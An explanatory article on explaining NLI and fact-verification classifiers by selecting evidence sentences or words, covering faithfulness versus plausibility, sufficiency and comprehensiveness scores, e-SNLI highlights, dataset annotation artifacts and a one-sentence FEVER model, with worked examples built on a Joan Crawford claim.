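# Selecting evidence sentences or individual words to explain natural language inference and fact verification models

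## What it means to explain a classifier by selecting text

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a person cannot work out from their millions or billions of internal numbers why a review was labelled negative. A popular way to explain a label is to mark the part of the input that supports it. Researchers call the marked text a rationale or a highlight. It may consist of whole sentences or individual words, and this choice affects how hard the rationale is to find and how much a reader can conclude from it.

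Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how people might use highlighted text. Someone who objects to a decision can point to words that the model should have used but didn't. A developer can separate errors where the model relied on the wrong passage from those where it made the wrong prediction from the right passage. A user who does not know the correct answer can decide how much to trust the model's answer. These uses all fail if the highlighted text had little to do with the decision.

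### Two tasks and a running example

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (the hypothesis follows from it), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. To build a large collection of such pairs, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for new captions that were definitely true, possibly true and definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", which entails "There are animals outdoors", is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". The resulting corpus, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises average only 14 tokens, which are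 words or pieces of words that a model processes as single units.

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. The standard dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the facts on purpose. The labels resemble those of NLI. The main difference is that an NLI model is given its premise, while a verification system has to find its evidence in a large collection of documents. FEVER also defines the third label strictly. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but the guidelines favoured "not enough information" for the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

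For every supported or refuted claim, the FEVER annotators recorded the sentences that justified their verdict. Under the guidelines, these sentences alone were meant to give them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. Text that people mark in this way is called a gold rationale.

The FEVER claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages" will serve as an example throughout. Its accompanying passage, from the Wikipedia article on the actress, includes the sentence "Crawford married four times." Other sentences describe her withdrawal from public life and her bad relations with her two older children. A system that selects sentences should return the whole sentence about the four marriages. A person with a highlighter might mark only "married four times", or just "married" and "four", which correspond to "marriages" and "four" in the claim.

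Work on NLI tends to highlight words because an SNLI premise is usually a single caption, so a sentence-level rationale would select all of it and explain nothing. For FEVER, the sentence is the natural unit because passages contain many sentences and the annotations mark sentences.

### A rationale as a mask

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of rationale as a mask, a list of zeros and ones where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "drop". The mask has one entry per sentence for sentence-level rationales and one per token for token-level rationales.

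If the Crawford passage has five sentences and the third is the evidence, the sentence-level mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A word-level mask has an entry for each word of the passage. It might be (0, 1, 1, 0) over the four words "Crawford married four times", with zeros everywhere else.

The number of possible masks doubles with each added unit, so a text of L units has 2 to the power L of them, counting the mask that keeps nothing. If the five sentences have 20 words each, the passage allows

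- 2⁵ = 32 selections of sentences;
- 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ selections of words.

A computer can run a classifier on all 32 sentence selections in a moment, but running it on every word selection would take about 40 trillion years at a billion selections per second. Requiring the rationale to have exactly ten words still leaves about 17 trillion options. Requiring the words to form one unbroken span leaves only 5,050, but such a span cannot include both "married" and a relevant word two sentences later without including everything between them. Restricting sentence selection can cause a milder form of this problem. Thorne and colleagues found that 16.82% of FEVER claims need several sentences in combination, so a system that can return only one sentence will miss part of the evidence for those claims.

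These numbers matter because a program that learns to select text usually has only the correct label to learn from. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes the learning problem as a search through all possible combinations of input features, guided only by whether the final prediction was right. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) connects the size of this search space to the instability of an influential earlier method, whose results varied widely between training runs. Many word-level methods avoid the search by scoring every word and keeping the highest-scoring ones, which is quick but can overlook words that matter only in combination.

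### Selecting before the prediction or explaining after it

A rationale can enter the picture at two different moments. In a select-then-predict model it comes first. One component, the selector, reads the input and produces a mask; a second component, the predictor, receives only what the mask lets through. In symbols, with ⊙ for applying a mask to a text:

mask = selector(text)

label = predictor(mask ⊙ text)

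For the Crawford claim, the selector receives the claim and the five sentences and picks the third, "Crawford married four times". The program removes the other four. The predictor then receives only the claim and the selected sentence, and outputs "supported". The removed sentences could affect that answer only by influencing the selector's choice.

For this to hold, the mask must be applied before the predictor begins to process the text. Transformers are the type of network behind both today's large language models and BERT, the 2018 model on which much of this research is based. As Jain and colleagues point out, a Transformer's representation of one word may carry information from any other word in the text. If a program processed the whole passage first and then kept only the representations of "married four times", those representations would still contain traces of the other sentences.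 Dai and Goebel therefore replace the unselected words with zeros before the predictor combines information from different words.

The alternative is a post-hoc explanation. An ordinary classifier, or full-context model, reads the whole input and gives its answer, and a separate procedure then estimates which parts mattered. The procedure usually produces attribution scores, one number per word. LIME, a well-known example, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the answers, and uses that model's weights as the scores. SHAP estimates how much a word adds to the output when it joins various combinations of the other words. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. Any of these scores can be turned into a rationale by keeping only the few highest-scoring words.

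Post-hoc methods are the more common choice. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) attributes their wide applicability to requiring no change to the classifier and no retraining. However, they only estimate which text matters to the classifier, which can still use every word the estimate left out. A select-then-predict model makes it certain which text reached the predictor, but it may withhold text that the predictor needed.

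### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight can look right to a reader and still misrepresent the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier papers had often conflated: plausibility, which is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness, which is how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process.

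A badly trained classifier might answer "supported" whenever a claim contains the word "four", whatever the evidence. It would get the Crawford claim right. Highlighting "married four times" in the passage would satisfy almost any reader but misrepresent how this classifier reached its answer. The correct explanation would highlight "four" in the claim and nothing in the passage, even though that would look absurd.

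An explanation is dangerous when it is convincing but unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation that convinces the judge may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge then has no reason to doubt it.

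Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also rule out measuring faithfulness against gold rationales, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may well point to the wrong text, and the comparison would penalise it for that. A match between a system's rationale and the sentence that FEVER annotators marked is therefore evidence only of plausibility.

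Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights described the model's reasoning.

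The same paper calls strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommends a graded measure instead. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most widely used graded measures work by removing text and watching what happens to the model's confidence. The usual formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted from the full input. The label stays fixed throughout, whether or not it was correct. Then

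sufficiency = p(full input) − p(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the rationale)

In a shortened Crawford passage, only one sentence mentions her marriages, and that sentence is the rationale. The following probabilities are invented. The model assigns "supported" a probability of 0.90 given the claim and the whole passage, 0.85 given the claim and the rationale alone, and 0.30 given the claim and the passage without the rationale.

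| Quantity | Calculation | Score | Good scores are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.90 − 0.85 | 0.05 | low |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.90 − 0.30 | 0.60 | high |

Both scores support the rationale. The model's confidence stays nearly as high when the input is reduced to the rationale, and most of it is lost when the rationale is removed.

The first score, sufficiency, is easy to misread because the formula measures a loss. A fully sufficient rationale scores about zero, and a high score is bad. The score is negative if the model becomes more confident when the surrounding text is removed. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, instead reports sufficiency with higher values as better, so comparing numbers from two papers requires checking the direction first.

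The full Crawford passage shows a weakness in the second score, comprehensiveness. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) uses the passage to illustrate alternative rationales, because a second sentence also settles the claim. It says that "Her first three marriages ended in divorce" and then how the last one ended, which makes four marriages. If a test removes "Crawford married four times", the model can still use this second sentence. Its probability might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88 (again an invented figure), for a comprehensiveness of 0.02. A score that low implies that the removed sentence hardly mattered, even if the model had relied on it. Such redundant evidence is a real concern in FEVER, where annotators accepted more than one sentence as evidence for 31.75% of claims. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues, whose model selects one sentence and predicts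 from it, judge their rationales by sufficiency and do not require comprehensiveness.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the difficulty to an assumption behind all such removal tests, that the parts of an input contribute to the decision independently. They state this assumption without endorsing it, and it fails when two sentences in the input can substitute for each other.

The two scores can also disagree about which of two rationales is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a constructed model that has four input features. When scores are rescaled so that the model's score for the full input is 1, one pair of features has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and another pair has 0.70 and 0.95. The first pair is better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better, and the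 second is better on comprehensiveness. Neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a rationale alone is ambiguous. It can mean that these words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them, and each score tests one of those claims. Anyone who publishes a rationale ought to say which they mean.

Researchers disagree about how far the tests apply to select-then-predict models. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as inherently faithful because we know which text the predictor received, and they report removal scores only for models that read the full input. If the predictor receives only the rationale, keeping only the rationale changes nothing, so sufficiency is zero by design. Jacovi and Goldberg object to such exemptions, arguing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim like any other and that models given this label should face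 the same tests as post-hoc methods. The objection has force because knowing what the predictor received doesn't show how the selector, which read the entire passage, chose that text.

### Inside the selected sentence

The guarantee also applies only to the selected unit as a whole. Glockner and colleagues note that a faithful sentence-level rationale does not indicate whether all the information in the sentence was relevant to the model. Jain and colleagues similarly concede that they know which text the predictor in their own select-then-predict system used, but do not clearly understand how it used that text.

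Even with a sentence as short as "Crawford married four times", the predictor could have reached its label in several ways. It may have matched "married" to "marriages" and compared the two numbers, as a careful reader would. It may have matched "four" in both texts without using the verb. It may have responded to the shared surname, or relied on the wording of the claim, which is never masked. All of these routes lead to "supported" with the same sentence-level mask, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

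A small change to the evidence would distinguish some of them. If the sentence said "Crawford married three times" and the predictor still output "supported", the number could not have determined the result. A word-level mask instead limits what the predictor receives. If it receives only "married" and "four" from the passage, it cannot have used the surname there, although it could still have used only one of the two words.

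## Word highlights in e-SNLI

Research on word-level rationales for NLI needs a record of which words people consider important. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) created one for all of SNLI. They hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them premise-hypothesis pairs with the correct labels. For each pair, a worker highlighted the words that seemed essential for the label, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. Each training pair received one annotation, and each validation or test pair received three.

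### The rules for highlighting

The rules depended on the label:

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one word | optional |
| Contradiction | at least one word | at least one word |
| Neutral | no words allowed | at least one word |

Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the reason for the neutral rule. Workers found neutral pairs confusing and tended to pick details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis. A neutral label depends instead on a detail in the hypothesis that the premise does not establish.

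The pairs below come from e-SNLI, with the neutral premise shortened. The bold words are illustrative highlights that obey the rules.

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A man in an orange vest **leans over** a pickup truck. | A man is touching a truck. |
| Contradiction | An adult dressed in black **holds a stick**. | An adult is walking away, **empty-handed**. |
| Neutral | A child in a swing laughs as a woman stands behind her. | A young **mother** is playing with her **daughter** in a swing. |

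Someone could often infer the label from the positions of the highlights alone. Highlights only in the hypothesis mean neutral, because the other two labels require a highlighted premise word. Highlights only in the premise mean entailment. Highlights in both sentences mean either entailment or contradiction, since a worker could also have marked "touching" in the truck example. SNLI has roughly equal numbers of the three labels, so applying these rules and guessing "contradiction" whenever both sentences contain highlights would give an accuracy of at least two thirds.

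The neutral rule also excludes words that are part of the reason. For the swing example, the worker wrote "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", which compares two words in the premise with two in the hypothesis. The worker could highlight only "daughter" and "mother", so a model that compared "child" with "daughter" would lose points for marking "child".

Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate for entailment was 19.55%, partly because workers often gave only one of several necessary points. The highlights for entailment are probably incomplete too, since workers based their explanations on the words they highlighted.

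### Where a highlight begins and ends

A single word often determines an SNLI label. "Children smiling and waving at a camera" contradicts "The kids are frowning" because "smiling" conflicts with "frowning". *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that workers highlighted only 18% of words, many of them nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The exact boundaries of the highlights are fairly arbitrary, however. In *LIREx*, Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) discuss the premise "A man wearing a red uniform and helmet stands on his motorbike" and the hypothesis "A man sitting in a car", which are labeled as a contradiction. One worker might mark "sitting in a car", another "a car" and another just "car", and all three would be reasonable. The label also has two separate reasons, since the man cannot stand and sit at once and a motorbike is not a car. A worker thinking of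 the first reason might mark only "sitting".

These choices affect F1, the usual score for comparing a system's words with a person's. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's words that the person also marked, with recall, the share of the person's words that the system also marked. It is low if either is low. Suppose a system marks only "car". If the person marked "in a car", precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. If the person marked "sitting in a car", F1 falls to 0.4, and if the person marked only "sitting", it is zero.

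LIREx includes a component that imitates the workers' highlighting. Given a label, the premise and the hypothesis, it predicts which hypothesis words to mark. Its F1 against the human highlights was 61.9%. Zhao and Vydiswaran then had two people judge, for 100 examples, whether the system's words contained the key information from the human ones, and the answer was yes for 90.5%. Boundary differences must explain part of this gap, but the question was also lenient, because a system that marked the entire hypothesis would have passed every time.

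The words that the component marks also depend on the label it receives. For a premise about a man playing the drums and the hypothesis "A woman is playing guitar on stage", it marked "playing" when given entailment, "woman" and "stage" when given neutral, and "woman" and "guitar" when given contradiction. It can therefore produce a plausible highlight for a wrong label. These highlights show which words people would probably cite for a label, but they are not evidence of how a classifier arrived at it.

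### LIME, Anchors and attention compared

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, tested whether highlights computed from a trained classifier match the human ones. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, and it labelled about 81% of pairs correctly. They compared three ways of finding its important words:

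- LIME, which scores words by altering the input, in this case by removing words.
- Anchors, which substitutes other words and looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same as long as they stay in place.
- Thresholded attention, which uses weights that the classifier computes anyway to decide how much each word contributes to its next step. Every word with a weight above a cutoff becomes a highlight.

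LIME and Anchors were designed for single texts, so Thorne and colleagues ran them once on the premise and once on the hypothesis. They also trained a version of the classifier with three penalties on its attention. One discourages spreading the weight evenly, and another pushes the smallest weight towards zero. The third pushes the largest weight in each sentence towards one, except that in neutral pairs it pushes the premise weights towards zero, in line with the e-SNLI rule for those pairs. They also trained a supervised model to predict highlights directly from the human annotations.

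The table gives precision, recall and F1 in percent. Where a pair had several annotations, a word counted as highlighted if any worker had marked it. The last row gives the scores for marking every word, with F1 calculated from the published precision.

| Method | Seconds per pair | Premise: precision / recall / F1 | Hypothesis: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.02 | 86.9 / 41.0 / 55.7 | 81.2 / 54.8 / 65.4 |
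| LIME | 64 | 60.6 / 48.3 / 53.7 | 57.0 / 66.9 / 61.6 |
| Anchors | 10 | 42.1 / 20.0 / 27.1 | 53.1 / 63.9 / 58.0 |
| Attention | 0.01 | 20.0 / 19.7 / 19.6 | 46.7 / 34.9 / 39.9 |
| Attention with all three penalties | – | 19.2 / 26.2 / 22.2 | 53.4 / 63.0 / 57.8 |
| Marking every word | – | 18.5 / 100 / 31.2 | 35.2 / 100 / 52.1 |

Among the methods not trained on the human highlights, LIME came closest to matching them and was the only one to do well on the premise. Plain attention scored below a baseline that marks every word in both sentences. The penalties raised attention's F1 on the hypothesis by 18 points, almost to the level of Anchors, but hardly helped on the premise.

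LIME's advantage requires much more computing time. At 64 seconds a pair on a single processor thread, LIME would take about a week to explain the 9,824 pairs in the test set, while thresholded attention would take under two minutes.

All these scores measure plausibility, so they don't show that LIME describes the classifier better than attention does. But LIME and plain attention picked very different premise words when explaining the same classifier, so at least one of them poorly identifies the words the classifier relied on.

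The supervised model shows that a system can score well without finding reasons. It tended to mark words that often appear in highlights, such as "man", "woman", "dog" and "people". Thorne and colleagues sampled 250 pairs and found that the premise and hypothesis shared all or part of the subject in 60% of them. A shared word gives little evidence of whether one sentence follows from the other. They concluded that NLI needs explanations that compare words across the two sentences, which a later section covers.

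### Clues in the hypothesis

A model can highlight the same words a person would and still have made its prediction for a different reason. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. The classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label, even though the task should be impossible without the premise.

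The clues come from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. To write something true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. To write something possible but unproven, they added a purpose or an adjective. To write something false, they used a negation or described people as sleeping. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that "Nobody" appears 52 times in SNLI hypotheses, always in contradiction examples. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits, because the instructions' example about two dogs used "animals outdoors" for entailment and "to catch a stick" for neutral.

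Hypotheses written by language models contain similar clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis is "The dogs are sleeping". A person would highlight "running" and "sleeping". A classifier that had learned to predict "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appears would give the right label, and an accurate attribution method would mark "sleeping". The highlight in the hypothesis would match the person's, although only the person compared the two sentences.

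The problem is worse for neutral pairs, because their human highlights lie entirely in the hypothesis. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis could therefore match them perfectly. For example, a person would highlight "to catch a stick", and such a classifier also associates this kind of phrase with the neutral label.

Written explanations are harder to get right from the hypothesis alone. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks that saw only the hypothesis, one to predict labels and the other to generate explanations. On the first 100 test examples, 66 labels were correct but only about 7 explanations were. Unlike a highlight, which only marks where words are, an explanation has to state how they are related.

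### Do full-context models use the clues?

A model that is given the premise may still use it, even if another model can succeed without it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92–93% on the easy pairs and 69–73% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues took this gap as evidence that the models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis, although the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

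Changing the premise while keeping the hypothesis the same is a more direct test. If the dogs in the earlier example were asleep in the field, a model that compares the two sentences should switch from contradiction to entailment, while one that relies only on the word "sleeping" should still predict contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited 300 SNLI premises this way by hand. They chose pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, where clues were most likely. One edit changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true.

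RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, scored 91% on ordinary SNLI pairs. For five of the six possible label changes, it gave the new correct label for 76–90% of the edited pairs. When the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, it did so for only 42%. This suggests that RoBERTa uses the premise in most cases, but that the wording of neutral hypotheses strongly influences its predictions.

Later results are mixed. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in a prompt, and found that reliance on partial input depends on the task and data. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa premises that contained no useful information. Its accuracy on easy hypotheses was still 23.3 percentage points higher than on hard ones, where it did worse than chance. RoBERTa may use the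 premise when it clearly determines the label and rely on the hypothesis when it doesn't, which would reconcile these findings.

In a model like this, a highlighted hypothesis word therefore indicates where to change the input. The model's response to that change shows whether the word mattered by itself or in relation to the premise.

### Predictions that survive on one word

A good sufficiency score does not guarantee a meaningful highlight. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can make the same prediction from words that do not explain it. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word that seems least important to the model, as long as the prediction stays the same. For SNLI, they removed words only from the hypothesis. They also tried several removals at each step to find the shortest possible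 result.

The classifier, a 2017 SNLI model called BiMPM, made the same predictions when hypotheses were reduced to an average of 1.5 words. In one example, the premise was "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.977, and still predicted it with a confidence of 0.706 when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing". The premise also mentions dancing, so the word would more naturally suggest entailment.

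Feng and colleagues asked crowd workers to label pairs with the full hypothesis and with the reduced one. With the reduced hypothesis, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% on entailment pairs and from 76.2% to 60.6% on contradictions. It barely changed on neutral pairs, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer to a fragment. In a separate comparison, workers showed little preference between the reduced hypotheses and ones made by deleting words at random.

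The proposed cause is overconfidence. Ordinary training does not teach a model to be uncertain about fragments, so it still gives confident answers when the input has lost its meaning. When Feng and colleagues trained the classifier further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average length of those inputs rose to 2.2 words with no loss of accuracy. This is an improvement, but two words are rarely enough to determine an SNLI label.

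Removing words can also change importance scores abruptly. In a question-answering example, removing one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word in the question to the least important. Highlights computed for the full sentence may therefore be a poor guide to how the model treats any part of it.

### Tests on newer models

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether human highlights help newer models learn. They used BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. During training, they added a penalty that pulled the last layer's attention towards the highlighted words. On e-SNLI, average label F1 was unchanged for BERT and Pythia and fell by 1–2% for the other two. Yet all four models could learn to predict which words people had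 highlighted, beating a baseline that marks nothing by 9–23%.

Kamp and colleagues also questioned what it means for highlighted words to be sufficient. Across several tasks, a rationale that preserved the model's confidence did not indicate that the model would label the full text correctly. They argue that the sufficiency score mostly measures how the surrounding words interact with the rationale, and they rename it "contextual impact".

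With larger models, researchers can simply ask for the evidence. *Lost in Interpretation* prompted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, to give a label, copy the supporting words from the input and write an explanation. On the English e-SNLI pairs, the results were:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Prediction changes when the copied words are masked | 65.7% | 58.3% |
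| Prediction stays the same when only the copied words remain | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| F1 against human evidence | 59.5% | 45.3% |

These F1 scores are not comparable with LIME's because the reference consisted of input words that appeared in the human-written explanations, rather than the original highlights. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also uses those explanations, putting them into prompts as worked examples.

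The masking results show that the copied words usually mattered to the prediction but were seldom enough to support it. Keeping only those words preserved the label about as often as a random choice among three labels would. In input reduction, one or two words were enough, but the experiments differ too much to show that newer models have overcome the problem. Feng and colleagues kept the whole premise and searched for words that would preserve the prediction, whereas the masking test kept only the words Qwen and Llama had selected and masked the rest of both sentences.

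## Selecting one evidence sentence for a FEVER claim

Selections of whole sentences are easier to compare than word highlights because people don't have to agree on where the evidence starts and ends within a sentence. But one sentence may not contain enough information to judge a claim, and a model that selects the right sentence may still not use it to reach a verdict.

### How annotators marked the evidence

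Thorne and colleagues showed each FEVER annotator the introduction of the Wikipedia page about the claim's main subject, along with the introductions of the pages linked from it. Annotators could also take evidence from any other page, and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

When sentences support or refute a claim only in combination, they form one evidence set. For example, verifying the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the US requires one sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, stating that this county is the most populous. For 12.15% of claims, the evidence comes from more than one page. A system must return every sentence in at least one set to get credit for its evidence.

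To check the annotations, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The experts selected 95.42% of the sentences that the regular annotators had marked, but the regular annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' sentences. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. A system can therefore lose points for choosing a good sentence that no annotator had marked. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that the competition's organisers annotated the additional evidence that competing systems found and added it to the test set.

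Glockner and colleagues used a simpler version of FEVER from the ERASER benchmark. This version supplies a relevant document for each claim and has only two labels, supported and refuted. One sentence is enough evidence for 96,702 of its 97,957 training claims, so limiting a model to a single sentence does little harm on this data.

### Scoring every sentence separately

Their model is a select-then-predict model built on BERT. It learns to choose a sentence from the correct labels alone, as follows:

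1. Split the document into sentences and pair the claim with each of them. Add one more pair that contains the claim and no sentence, because some claims can be judged without evidence.
2. Run the same BERT classifier on each pair separately. It outputs one number per label, called a logit, and a higher logit means a stronger preference for that label.
3. Take the highest logit of each pair as the model's confidence in that pair.
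4. Convert the confidences into weights that add up to 1.
5. Calculate a loss for each pair, which is large when the pair gives the correct label a low probability. Multiply each loss by its weight and adjust the classifier to reduce the sum.

With cᵢ for the confidence in pair i and lᵢ for its loss, the last two steps are

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ

The conversion in the first formula is called a softmax. The number τ, the temperature, controls how evenly it spreads the weight.

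To make a prediction, the model scores all the pairs and keeps the one with the highest confidence. The sentence in that pair is the rationale, and the label with the highest logit for that pair is the answer.

The softmax prevents the model from lowering the total loss without learning anything about the labels. If the raw confidences were multiplied by the losses, the model could push the total towards minus infinity by making every confidence hugely negative. Because the softmax weights must add up to 1, the model can reduce the weight of one pair only by increasing the weight of another, and the total is lowest when the weight goes to a pair that leads to the correct label.

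### One training step

This example uses invented logits for the claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages", whose correct label is "supported". There are three candidates, and τ is 1. The last column gives the weights after one adjustment. For simplicity, the adjustment changes the logits directly, with a step size of 1, whereas real training changes the BERT parameters that produce them.

| Candidate | Logits: supported / refuted | Confidence | Loss | Weight | Weight after one step |
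|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| "Crawford married four times" | 2.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Sentence about her older children | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.31 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The total loss is 0.21 × 0.31 + 0.58 × 0.13 + 0.21 × 1.31 ≈ 0.42, and two-thirds of it comes from the sentence about the children. After the step, the total is 0.25.

This step shifts weight from the candidate with the large loss to the sentence about the marriages. It also pushes the prediction for every candidate towards the correct label, in proportion to the candidate's weight. The logits for the sentence about the children move towards "supported", from 0.0 and 1.0 to 0.15 and 0.66, even though that sentence has nothing to do with the number of marriages. This side effect becomes important for film reviews.

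A lower temperature τ makes the model put most of its weight on one sentence sooner. The marriage sentence's starting weight would have been 0.79 with τ at 0.5 and 0.45 with τ at 2.

Glockner and colleagues use one network to select the sentence and predict the label, so they avoid training a separate selector and predictor together, an approach the next section covers. But the same logits determine both the sentence and the label, so the model selects whichever sentence produces the most confident prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

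When gold rationales are available, an additional loss can train the model to score the annotated sentence higher and the others lower.

### Results on FEVER

Glockner and colleagues trained each of their models three times from different random starting points. The table gives average percentages. "Both correct" means the model predicted the right label and selected all the sentences of one gold rationale. DeYoung and colleagues' pipeline uses one BERT model to choose a sentence and another to classify it.

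| Model | Trained on gold rationales | Label accuracy | Rationale F1 | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context BERT | – | 90.2 | – | – |
| Pipeline | yes | 87.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| One-sentence model | no | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| One-sentence model | yes | 90.7 | 91.9 | 83.9 |

Restricting the model to one evidence sentence barely reduced its accuracy. In most cases it chose the annotated sentence, even though it had seen no evidence annotations in training. Training on the annotated sentences raised rationale F1 by 12 points and label accuracy by less than one point.

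The one-sentence model without gold rationales gave the right label for 90.1% of claims, but it gave both the right label and the right sentence for only 72.2%. For about 18% of claims, it gave the right label but selected a sentence that no annotator had marked as sufficient. Some of these sentences were probably valid evidence that the annotators had missed. In other cases, the model may have been able to label the claim without the sentence.

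The scores of the unselected sentences point to the second explanation. Nearly all of them scored close to the minimum in the model trained on gold rationales, but a considerable number scored close to the maximum in the model trained only on labels. Many different sentences apparently led the latter model to an equally confident verdict, as we would expect if the verdict came from the claim.

### Labels that the claim gives away

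Like SNLI hypotheses, FEVER claims contain clues to their labels. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, and it labelled 61.7% of them correctly, with three possible labels. Negations were the strongest clue. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" and 90% of occurrences of "yet to" were in refuted claims, because annotators often negated a true claim to make a false one.

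With only two labels, models can predict the label from the claim alone even more accurately. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 79.1% with the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence as well. An accuracy of 90% on this task is therefore much weaker proof that a model uses the evidence than it appears to be.

The pair with no sentence was meant to detect when the claim alone was enough to predict the label. Glockner and colleagues' model rarely selected this pair, which they take as a sign that the evidence helped at least partly. But every other pair also contains the claim, so a phrase in it such as "did not" can raise the "refuted" logit for all of them. A relevant sentence then needs only a slightly higher logit to be selected, even if the claim determined the label.

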